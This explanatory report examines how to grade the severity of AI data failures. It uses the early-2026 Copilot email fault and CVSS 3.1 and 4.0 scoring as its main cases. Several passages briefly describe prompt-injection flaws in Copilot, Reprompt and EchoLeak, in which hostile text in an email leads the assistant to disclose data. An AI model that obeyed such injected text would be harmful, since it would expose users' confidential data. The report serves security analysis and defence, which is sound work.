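# Severity scoring for failures of AI systems that handle sensitive data

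## What does a severity grade measure, and why are AI data failures hard to grade?

A severity grade is a number or category for how bad a flaw or incident is. Security teams grade software weaknesses, hospitals grade errors in care, and data-protection specialists grade leaks of personal records, mostly to decide what to fix, report or investigate first. The best-known scale in software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Hospitals use harm indices, which sort errors by what happened to the patient. These scales were developed before companies gave AI assistants access to their email and files, and an assistant can fail in ways that leave a grader with very little information.

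### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and the other Office programs. It answers questions by searching the user's own emails, documents and chats. To keep some material from it, a company can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on an email and write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes anything with that label. Tony Redmond, who runs a series of guides for Office administrators, tested this control in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). He sent a labelled message about an invented Project Bunny and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that an internal reference existed but that it could not disclose the content.

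That control failed in January and February 2026, when a code error let Copilot pick up and summarise labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts. The error did not affect inboxes, but a sent message often includes the thread it replies to, so TechRadar presumes in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* that incoming mail was exposed too.

The timeline of the fault is unclear. According to Microsoft, customers first reported it on 21 January, and the company issued a service alert, CW1226324, on 3 February. The Stack, a technology news site that saw a log of the alerts, reports that Microsoft found the code error and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later Microsoft gave 21 January as the start date, without explaining whether a faulty update went out that day or the first complaint came in. Few people paid attention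 to the alert until the news site BleepingComputer wrote about it on 18 February, perhaps because Microsoft had described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which could as easily mean a clumsy summary as a failed security control. By 20 February, according to TechInformed, Microsoft's fix had reached most of the affected environments. Microsoft had not disclosed when the defect entered the code, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed.

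Willing reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) reposted the alert on its support portal and logged the problem internally. Microsoft told the press that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see.

Microsoft tagged the fault an "advisory", which usually means limited scope or impact, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*. The tag is a severity grade on a scale with only two steps. Microsoft's guide to service health uses "incident" for a critical issue in which a service or a major function is unavailable, such as when people cannot send email. An "advisory" is a problem that affects some users while the service keeps running, and it is often intermittent or limited in scope and user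 impact. Copilot kept running throughout. Because the scale is built around availability, a confidentiality failure in a working service is very unlikely to be graded an incident, however many emails are involved.

The lower grade, advisory, also covers a very wide range of problems. The University of Pennsylvania's *Microsoft's Incident Report for PennO365* (2025) includes an advisory about users who could not add banner images to event pages, and its *Microsoft's Incident Report for PennO365* (2026) includes one about people who joined an emergency call and could not mute themselves. Microsoft did warn that the scope of the Copilot fault might change, which makes the tag a provisional grade, given on incomplete facts and due for revision. But the company attaches much the same warning to routine notices, including one from October 2026 about downloading webinar registrations, so the warning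 is weak evidence that anyone expected a revision.

### What grades mix together

Some of the trouble lies in the word "severity", which people use for several different quantities.

Severity is how bad the consequences are, while risk also includes how likely they are. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Software security has long blurred severity and risk. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores for known flaws. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", yet lists deciding the order of repairs as one of its two common uses, although a sensible order also depends on likelihood.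 The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, similarly warns against using the Base score alone to assess risk, because that score describes the flaw itself, apart from any one user's setting.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An incident is an event that caused harm or came close to it, which is a broader sense than the one in Microsoft's service notices. Copilot had one of each within a few weeks. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis published details of "Reprompt", a vulnerability that could expose data from the consumer version of Copilot after a single click. It relied on prompt injection, which is hidden or hostile text that an AI model follows as if it were an instruction. Microsoft patched it on 13 January, according to TechInformed. The email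 fault was an incident. It needed no attacker and no click on a bad link, and the summaries already existed by the time Microsoft wrote about it.

It is harder to say whether those summaries amount to harm. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of certain listed kinds, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. The listed harms include injury, damage to property and "a breach of obligations under the applicable law intended to protect fundamental" rights. If processing a confidential email against the customer's instructions breaches such an obligation, the harm was complete when Copilot wrote the summary, even if the only person who read it was the person who wrote the email. If it does not, the case looks more like a hazard. A company's DLP rule is not itself a law,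 so the answer will vary with the contents of the email and the country. The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), has an AI-generated label that classifies the case as direct harm, though the OECD cautions readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view.

A failure can also be wide in scope but low in intensity, or the reverse. Scope is how many people, records or systems the failure affected, and intensity is how badly it affected each one. (CVSS 3.1 uses "Scope" more narrowly, for whether damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Version 4.0 dropped that metric.) A leak of one person's medical history and a leak of a million office phone numbers might get the same middling grade for opposite reasons, and readers can't tell from the grade which kind of failure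 it was.

The senders had marked the emails confidential, which gives some indication of the Copilot fault's intensity, but there is little to indicate its scope. Redmond mentions 15 million paid Copilot seats, but that figure is neither an estimate of the scope nor an upper limit on it. When Microsoft announced the email control in 2025, it told customers that they didn't need a Copilot licence to use it and that it worked only for emails sent on or after 1 January 2025. Only customers who had set up a rule using the control could be affected by its failure, and Microsoft has not said how many had.

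### What people do with a grade

Repair teams use grades to decide what to fix first, and a rough ordering is often enough for that. Legal reporting requires more than a rough ordering because the category has consequences. Perset and Aranda wrote their definition of a "serious" AI incident to align with the one proposed for the European Union's AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. They add that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently, so a fault could be reportable in one country but not in another. They also say that many small incidents may add up to a serious one, which a grader can discover only by counting them.

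Comparing severity over time is the most demanding use of a grade because the scale has to stay the same, and the CVSS scale has changed. Under version 2, the NVD rated every score from 7.0 to 10.0 as High. Under version 3, High ends at 8.9, and scores from 9.0 to 10.0 fall into a new category, Critical. The number of High flaws therefore falls across the change partly because of the relabelling.

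Most severity grades are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them, so arithmetic on them is limited. CVSS starts from ordinal rankings, in which FIRST places a flaw that an attacker can exploit across a network above one that requires access to the local machine, and places both above one that requires physical contact. The ranking does not specify how much worse each is than the next. Two Mediums therefore do not add up to a Critical, and the average of a Low and a Critical is not a Medium in any useful sense, though people often compute such averages.

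Grades are also worth comparing only if different people would give the same ones. Raw agreement flatters raters when one grade is far commoner than the others. Suppose two people each sort 100 faults, and each calls 90 of them advisories and 10 of them incidents. If they handed out the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they in fact agree on 90, most of that agreement is worth nothing. Kappa corrects for this:

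kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

That gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Unweighted kappa counts a disagreement between Low and Medium as heavily as one between Low and Critical, so researchers who study ordinal grades often use a weighted version that penalises wider gaps more.

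### Why AI data failures resist grading

Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may not. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security firm AppOmni, points out in CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* that because of this variation, a confidentiality label on the data does not guarantee that the model will follow it. If an assistant reveals a labelled file in one conversation out of fifty, a tester who tries twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may well grade the fault as unconfirmed. The Copilot fault seems to have been simpler, a code error that let the wrong folders through, which probably helped Microsoft find the cause within hours.

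Logs usually help establish what happened, but those for AI assistants can be incomplete. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes an earlier Copilot fault that undermined customers' ability to detect unauthorised access through their audit logs. Microsoft also offered the preview version of the email control, in mid-2025, without alerts or audit records. However, CPO Magazine notes that Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and responses, with citations to the material behind each answer, and that administrators can search them. A diligent customer might therefore still have been able to work out which labelled emails Copilot had drawn on in January 2026. Only Microsoft could publish a total across all customers.

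Data can also outlast the failure. Once an assistant has summarised an email, the summary is a second copy, and deleting the email does not delete it. Some assistants keep a memory between conversations. An AI agent, which can take actions through tools as well as answer questions, can write the material into a file or send it to someone else. Training is the extreme case, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns, may retain fragments of its training text that nobody can delete as they would a file. Microsoft says that it does not train on Copilot interactions, so this risk probably does not apply to the emails of early 2026, but it does arise elsewhere. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* mentions researchers who found thousands of corporate secrets in one popular training dataset. Their finding does not establish that any model can reproduce those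 secrets, but a grader would have to allow for the possibility, with no date on which the exposure ends.

Finally, a control can fail completely without any proven disclosure, as the Copilot case shows. Microsoft argues that users saw only what they could already see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts that this is technically true but calls it beside the point, since the customer's rule governed what the AI could process, not what the user was cleared to see. Both have a point. Judged by its outcome, the fault may have done almost no damage, because people received summaries of their own emails, but the rule still failed in the folder where every sent confidential email ends up. Redmond concedes that drafts matter less, because the writer has not yet shared them with anyone, but says Copilot still should not violate the policy.

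The defence also depends on permissions being sensible. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports security experts' concern about how much employees have permission to see. That hardly matters for a person's own drafts, but it would matter a good deal if a similar fault reached shared folders. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed internal boundaries, so the reassuring account of the outcome rests on the company's word.

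A grading scheme for such failures has to decide what grade to give when nobody outside the vendor knows the scope. Existing practice is inconsistent. When a vendor withholds all details of a vulnerability, NVD staff assume the worst case and assign 10.0, the top of the scale, whereas Microsoft withheld the number of affected customers and used the lower of its two labels.

In the second, nobody notices. Redmond's organisation was on Microsoft's list of those affected, but he learned of the fault from a reader's comment on his website, and by the time he ran a test, the fix had already arrived. If other customers hadn't complained, there might have been no alert for the reader to mention. A silent failure, which sets off no alarm and is found only by audit, complaint or chance, can run for months before anyone can grade it. What grade should it get then, and should the silence itself affect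 that grade?

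## How does CVSS turn a flaw into a number?

CVSS is the natural scale to try for a fault like Copilot's, because security teams already know it and Microsoft uses it to score vulnerabilities in Copilot. But FIRST built it for attacks on software, and it gives graders no way to record that they don't know how many people a failure reached or how long it lasted.

An analyst who scores a flaw picks a value for each of several metrics, such as how close an attacker has to get, and a formula or lookup table turns those values into a score. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as Medium, the step below High. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the chosen values too, so that others can see how the analyst reached it. The values are written as a line of abbreviations called a vector string, in which "AV:N" means Attack Vector: Network.

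The current version of CVSS is 4.0, which FIRST released on 1 November 2023. Version 3.1, which the NVD adopted in September 2019, is still common, and its formula can be written in a few lines.

### The metrics of version 3.1

The CVSS 3.1 Base score is calculated from eight metrics. Four describe how easy the flaw is to exploit, three describe the damage, and the eighth, Scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary.

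| Metric | What it records | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
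| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component's security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the equation) |
| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity | Loss of trustworthiness in the data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability | Loss of access to the system | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

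The Confidentiality metric matters most for data failures, and scoring it takes considerable judgement. High covers a leak of everything in the component, or a partial leak with a direct and serious effect, such as the theft of an administrator's password. Low covers a leak where the attacker cannot choose what comes out, or where the amount or kind of loss is limited. Neither definition specifies a number of records.

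FIRST also tells the analyst to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the system's usual defences. If the flaw appears only in a certain configuration, the analyst scores the component as though it had that configuration. The Base score for the Copilot email fault therefore does not depend on the share of customers who had set up a data loss prevention rule. The analyst scores only what the attacker gains. If someone could already read a file and can now change it too, the analyst scores Integrity and leaves Confidentiality at None.

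### The arithmetic

The equations, identical to those in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, start with two intermediate quantities:

Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

If Scope is Unchanged, the rest is short:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Base score = Impact + Exploitability

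If Scope is Changed, different constants apply:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

In both cases the analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth. If Impact is zero or below, the score is 0, no matter how easy the attack is.

The ISS is 1 minus the product of the fractions that each kind of damage leaves intact. One High rating gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each extra kind of damage adds less than the one before. With Scope Unchanged, Impact contributes at most 5.9 points and Exploitability at most 3.9. The fifteenth-power term in the Scope Changed formula matters only near the top of the scale, subtracting 0.0003 of a point for one High rating and about 0.6 for three.

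Constants in the CVSS formula such as 8.22 and 6.42 were fitted to expert judgment rather than measured. FIRST's working group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted the vulnerabilities into Low, Medium, High and Critical. It then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores approximately matched the categories. FIRST accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values that its experts considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

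### EchoLeak: 7.5 or 9.3

EchoLeak is a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft published in June 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where Microsoft's entry describes a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. GCVE (2025), a database that gathers CVE records, shows two Base scores for it under CVSS version 3.1. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (Critical), and the NVD gave it 7.5 (High).

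Microsoft and the NVD agree on six of the eight metrics. Both chose Network, Low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, with Confidentiality High and Availability None. Exploitability is therefore the same in both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The NVD set Integrity to None and Scope to Unchanged. The ISS is then the Confidentiality weight, 0.56, and Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding Exploitability gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

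Microsoft set Integrity to Low and Scope to Changed. The ISS rises to 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.657, and the Changed equation gives an Impact of 4.72. Adding Exploitability gives 8.60, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

Changing one metric at a time separates the two effects. The 8.2 and 8.6 below are illustrative scores calculated from FIRST's weights, and neither Microsoft nor the NVD published them.

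| Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Neither change alone raises the score to Critical. The whole 1.8-point gap comes from two classification decisions, since nobody disputes how much the attacker could read or how easily.

Both decisions are arguable. FIRST defines Scope in terms of a "security authority", a mechanism that decides who may access what. If the user's Microsoft 365 permissions govern both Copilot and the mailbox it reads, there is one authority and Scope stays Unchanged. If Copilot has its own boundary, a leak of email through it crosses into another component and Scope is Changed. On Integrity, one could argue that hidden instructions corrupt Copilot's output, or that the attacker only read stored data and changed none of it. The record lists the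 chosen values without reasons.

Microsoft's vector also includes three optional Temporal metrics, which adjust the Base score for current conditions. Microsoft rated the exploit code as Unproven (0.91), the fix as official (0.95) and the report as Confirmed (1). The adjusted score is 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1. This lowered EchoLeak's score from Critical to High by the day of publication, although the headline number stayed at 9.3.

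AI systems are also harder to score because an injection may work on some attempts and fail on others. In version 3.1, FIRST describes a Low complexity attack as one with repeatable success. If an injection like EchoLeak worked one time in twenty and an analyst therefore chose High complexity, the NVD's score of 7.5 would drop to 5.9. That reduction seems too large, since an attacker can send twenty emails with almost as little effort as one.

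### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* has eleven Base metrics. It drops Scope and instead has analysts rate Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent systems" that the damage reaches. In version 3.1, an analyst who marked Scope as Changed scored only the component that suffered the worse outcome. The version 4.0 vector includes both sets of damage.

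The analyst still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), a database that serves only a smart speaker belongs to the same system as the speaker. A mailbox serves Outlook as well as Copilot, so by that test email that leaks through Copilot looks like damage to a subsequent system. An analyst who treats Microsoft 365 as one product would disagree. Analysts would probably still argue about EchoLeak as they did over its Scope, but the new vector would at least show readers where each analyst had put the leak.

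Two other changes make the scoring suit AI assistants better. FIRST narrowed Attack Complexity to defences that the attacker must actively defeat. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions such as a race that the attacker may have to run several times, so the number of attempts no longer counts as complexity. User Interaction, which was either None or Required in version 3.1, can now be None, Passive or Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction, such as opening a web page that someone has tampered with. It plausibly also covers a user whose ordinary question leads an assistant to read a poisoned email.

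The bigger change is in how the metrics become a score. Version 4.0 has no formula in the old sense. FIRST took the roughly 15 million possible combinations of Base, Threat and Environmental metrics and sorted them into 270 groups of comparable severity, which it calls MacroVectors. Each group is a combination of levels on a few sub-scales:

- three levels for Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction together;
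- two for Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements;
- five for damage to the vulnerable system, combined with how much the customer cares about it;
- three for damage to subsequent systems;
- three for whether attackers are known to be using the flaw.

Multiplying these (3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3) gives the 270 groups. Experts then compared examples from the groups, and FIRST used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. FIRST also asked experts where the category boundaries should fall to stay consistent with version 3, and it spread the groups across the scores available in each category.

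To score a flaw, a calculator finds the flaw's group and looks up that group's score, which belongs to the most severe combination in it. If the flaw is less severe than that combination, the calculator counts the steps between them on each sub-scale and converts each count into a proportional share of the gap to the next group down. It subtracts the average of these shares from the group's score and rounds to one decimal place. The scores still rest on expert ranking, but analysts can no longer trace them by hand from a few weights.

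FIRST also added Supplemental metrics, which never alter the score. One is Safety, which a vendor can mark as Present if exploiting the flaw could cause at least major injury to one or more people, using the categories of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. The customer can also enter Safety among the Environmental metrics, which describe the customer's own setting, and there it raises the score. FIRST allows this Safety value only for damage to Integrity or Availability. If a violent former partner used a leaked address to find someone, the harm would come from a loss of Confidentiality, so the customer could not enter it as Safety.

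### The Copilot email fault as a CVSS score

The scores below are an illustrative calculation from FIRST's rules, not a rating by Microsoft or the NVD.

CVSS describes attacks and this fault had no attacker, so the grader has to invent one. The closest fit is an ordinary Copilot user, who reaches it over the network, needs a normal account and gets the summary by asking. The metrics are then Attack Vector Network, Attack Complexity Low, Privileges Required Low, User Interaction None and Scope Unchanged. Exploitability comes to 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. The grader could instead treat the user as an innocent participant and set Privileges Required to None and User Interaction to Required. Version 3.1 gives Low privileges and Required interaction the same weight, 0.62, so the exploitability score doesn't change.

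If Integrity and Availability stay at None, the score depends entirely on Confidentiality.

| Confidentiality | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Low | 4.3 (Medium) | 5.3 (Medium) |
| High | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) |

In version 3.1, Low adds 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41 to Exploitability and High adds 3.60. In version 4.0, the two cases fall into different groups in the lookup. Mend.io's *CVE-2022-0579* (2022), an entry on a missing permission check in Snipe-IT software, lists the same metric values as the High case and a score of 7.1. Anyone can enter the other values in NVD's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*.

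The Low score also shows a side effect of the lookup. Version 4.0 would still give 5.3 if the same fault caused Low damage to Integrity and Availability as well, because the calculator has no less severe group to measure towards. Version 3.1 scores the two cases 4.3 and 6.3. Version 4.0 therefore distinguishes less finely between flaws in the range where small data failures tend to fall.

If users saw only what they were already authorised to see, as Microsoft says, the Confidentiality value is None and the score is 0.0, because FIRST counts only what the attacker gains. The NVD would not publish such a score, since the CVE programme's definition excludes flaws with no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low is defensible if Copilot's processing of a labelled email counts as some loss of secrecy in itself, though FIRST defines confidentiality in terms of authorised and unauthorised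 users, and Copilot is not a user. High requires that someone learned something seriously damaging, or that the grader assumes someone might have.

A rating of None follows the rules most faithfully if Microsoft's account holds. But a score of 0.0 reflects only what the imagined attacker gained, and leaves out the customer's loss of control over what the software could process. The wording for High Integrity includes "a complete loss of protection", which seems to describe a failed data loss prevention rule, but FIRST's example is an attacker who can modify every protected file, and Copilot modified none.

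A customer who suspects that the fault crossed a real boundary could also set Scope to Changed, arguing that the labelling system is a separate security authority. The version 3.1 scores would then be 5.0 for Low and 7.7 for High. The same fault can therefore score from 0.0 to 7.7 before anyone has established how many emails Copilot summarised.

### What happens when facts are missing

FIRST requires analysts to give every Base metric a value, with no option to mark one unknown, and tells them to assume the reasonable worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes this as a plausible, high-impact scenario that fits how people usually deploy and attack the product, which is not necessarily the worst imaginable. FIRST also tells analysts to consider only outcomes they are confident an attacker could achieve. That confidence is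 hard to justify for Copilot, because although some of the summarised drafts very likely contained something damaging, it is much less clear that anyone unauthorised could have reached them.

The NVD's rule for undisclosed details, which gives a flaw with no details a 10.0, is a stricter form of the same idea, but its staff apply it unevenly. The NVD compares its scores with those from other organisations and gives reasons where they differ. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/16/2025* (2025), an analyst raised one flaw's Confidentiality from Low to High because the source listed no limiting factors. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/04/2025* (2025), an analyst instead chose the milder grade, changing another flaw's Scope from Changed to Unchanged with the comment "Unclear if Scope change occurs." This lowered the score by only 0.2 points because every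 impact was already High.

Two entries are too few to establish a policy, but the habit may explain the NVD's choice for EchoLeak, where an unexplained boundary alone accounted for 1.1 points.

For the optional metrics, an analyst can choose "Not Defined", which stands for a default value. The defaults have become harsher in one respect:

| Missing information | Default in version 3.1 | Default in version 4.0 |
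|---|---|---|
| Whether attackers can or do exploit the flaw | High (exploit code is mature) | Attacked |
| How much the customer's data matters | Medium | High |
| Whether a fix exists | Unavailable | No such metric |
| Whether the report is reliable | Confirmed | No such metric |

A plain Base score in CVSS 4.0 is calculated as if attackers are using the flaw and the customer would suffer catastrophic harm from it. According to FIRST's own guide, only three to five percent of CVE entries have known exploits. FIRST chose these defaults because it expects customers to adjust them downwards with their own information, but many customers only ever see the Base score.

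Version 3.1 had one metric for doubt about a report, called Report Confidence. An analyst could mark a report as Confirmed (weight 1), Reasonable (0.96) or Unknown (0.92), and the weight multiplied the Base score. FIRST's example of Unknown was an intermittent crash that nobody could reproduce. Someone who saw an AI assistant leak a document once and couldn't make it happen again is in a similar position. A rating of Unknown would have lowered EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 8.6 and its severity from Critical to High.

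FIRST dropped the Report Confidence metric in version 4.0. That was a loss, because no other metric distinguished a well-understood flaw from a rumour. But Report Confidence handled uncertainty oddly. Doubt about a report lowered the score, while missing facts for other metrics raised it, and anyone who saw only an 8.6 could not tell whether the flaw was milder than a 9.3 or just less certain. It would not have helped much with the email fault either. Microsoft had confirmed the fault, so the report would have counted as Confirmed even though the number of customers affected was unknown.

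Version 4.0 does treat a missing value as unevaluated in one case, the Supplemental Safety metric. If a vendor gives no value for it, the score does not change, and FIRST says explicitly that this does not mean there is no safety impact.

### What has no metric

CVSS deliberately excludes the number of people affected. FIRST lists "number of customers impacted" among the factors that organisations should weigh separately, along with regulatory requirements and financial losses. The nearest metric in version 4.0 is Value Density, which describes how much an attacker gains from a single successful attack. It is a Supplemental metric, so it does not change the score. FIRST gives a single email client as an example of Diffuse value and a central email server as an example of Concentrated value. The Copilot fault is hard to classify because each summary drew on one person's mailbox, but one code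 error affected mailboxes across many organisations.

The kind of data affects the score only indirectly. An analyst can choose High for Confidentiality when the leaked material is serious enough, but CVSS has no metric that distinguishes medical records from passwords. The customer can also use the Environmental metrics to state how important confidentiality is to its own organisation. In version 3.1, this setting has a large effect on the score. If we score the Copilot fault with Confidentiality High, a hospital that sets the requirement to High gets 8.3, and a firm that sets it to Low gets 4.7. However, the setting applies to the system as a whole, so a mailbox that holds both lunch plans and biopsy results gets a single number.

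In CVSS version 3.1, FIRST introduced a framework for extensions, which SecurityWeek reported would let sectors such as privacy and healthcare score factors outside the core standard. An extension could cover the number of people affected and the sensitivity of their data, but it would be separate from the official score.

Hosted AI services also don't fit the division of labour that FIRST assumes, in which vendors supply the Base metrics and customers add what they know about threats and their own setting. FIRST reasons that only customers have that information. For a hosted assistant such as Copilot, the vendor runs the software, can see across all customers, and applies the fix. Microsoft's EchoLeak entry has a tag marking the product as an exclusively hosted service. A customer still knows best which mailboxes matter, but may not know whether the fault ever affected those mailboxes.

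Neither version has a metric for how long a flaw went undetected. A flaw gets the same Base score whether it leaked data for an afternoon or for three years. Version 4.0 comes closest with its definition of Integrity, which now includes cases where insufficient logging lets a user deny having taken a critical action. That definition might apply to the earlier Copilot fault that left gaps in customers' audit logs, but it doesn't account for how long the gaps lasted.

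In CVSS 4.0, customers can set the Exploit Maturity metric to "Unreported" if they know of no attacks, no public demonstration code and no tools for exploiting the flaw. This gives a lower score than the worst-case default, which stays in place if they never check. The lower score makes sense for most software flaws, because attacks tend to leave traces that somebody eventually reports. But if a failure leaves no trace, customers will find nothing even if someone's data has leaked.

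## How well does CVSS hold up as a measure of severity?

Security researchers dispute how well CVSS measures the severity of ordinary software flaws, which FIRST designed it to score. Their objections matter for AI too, because analysts who score the same web browser flaw differently are unlikely to agree more closely about a failure in an assistant that reads email.

### The formula

In December 2018, researchers at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a critique of CVSS that people still cite. They argued that too many organisations treat the Base score as the risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. They also criticised the arithmetic, because the formula multiplies the weights of ordered labels as if they were measurements. For example, a High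 for Confidentiality counts about two and a half times as much as a Low, and FIRST did not publish the data behind that ratio.

Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, repeated the charge that FIRST had justified the formula neither formally nor empirically. They also noted that FIRST accepted deviations of up to half a point when it fitted the formula. They calculated that, if errors of that size follow a bell curve, a flaw that scores 8.9 has about a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. That probably overstates the problem, because half a point was the largest deviation FIRST accepted, not a typical one. Howland goes further in *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken*, arguing that the specification is also inconsistent and that the scores do not meaningfully describe severity.

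The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the NVD, tested the formula against the opinions it is supposed to capture (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*). The study began with 66 of the 2,592 combinations of metric values that version 3.1 allows. Those 66 account for 90% of the flaws in the NVD. Twelve volunteers from the FIRST group that maintains CVSS compared the combinations by severity, and the researchers merged their judgements with a voting algorithm. Many sets of scores could fit the merged judgements, so the researchers chose the set closest to the real CVSS scores. That set differed from the real scores by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

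The formula closely reproduces its maintainers' judgement. Jonathan Spring, who led the original critique, helped establish this. Mell and colleagues concede that FIRST released too little information for anyone to repeat the original fitting. Their result also doesn't show whether the maintainers judge severity correctly. Many of the volunteers worked for technology suppliers such as Cisco, Microsoft and Dell. If such people undervalue leaks of personal data, the formula will too, and it will still match their judgement.

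In any case, 0.13 points is small next to the 1.8 points by which Microsoft and the NVD differed over EchoLeak.

### The raters

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each participant scored four flaws under version 3.1 from short descriptions, and the researchers took the correct answers from FIRST's worked examples. They focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three metrics that experienced raters had described as troublesome. Participants rated all three inconsistently, even for some of the most common types of flaw.

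Participants disagreed about Attack Vector, for example. For a Google Chrome flaw triggered when a victim loads malicious content, about 70% chose Network, which matches FIRST's guidance, and 30% chose Local. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, 60% chose Local, which FIRST recommends because the malicious PDF attacks a program on the victim's own machine, and 40% chose Network. Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw and 0.21 for the Acrobat flaw. When a flaw requires a click but no account, choosing Network instead of Local typically raises the score by a full point.

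Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Each person had scored four flaws, so the chance of changing any given rating may be much lower than 68%. If one changed rating was enough to count, and changes were independent, a one-in-four chance of changing each rating would produce this figure (1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68). Even a one-in-four chance is high for a label that many firms use to set repair deadlines.

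Wunder and colleagues found that mistakes had more to do with the metrics than with the raters' experience or their knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of the raters had never read. They cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of CVSS version 2 ratings fell in a different severity category from the NVD's.

There are some reasons to discount these results. Participants worked from a paragraph of text, but they reported that a real assessment usually involves about ten people. FIRST has since dropped Scope, the metric that raters found hardest to understand. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful. The experts in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros: We need CVSS, warts and all* also consider it the best unified way to share how severe a flaw is.

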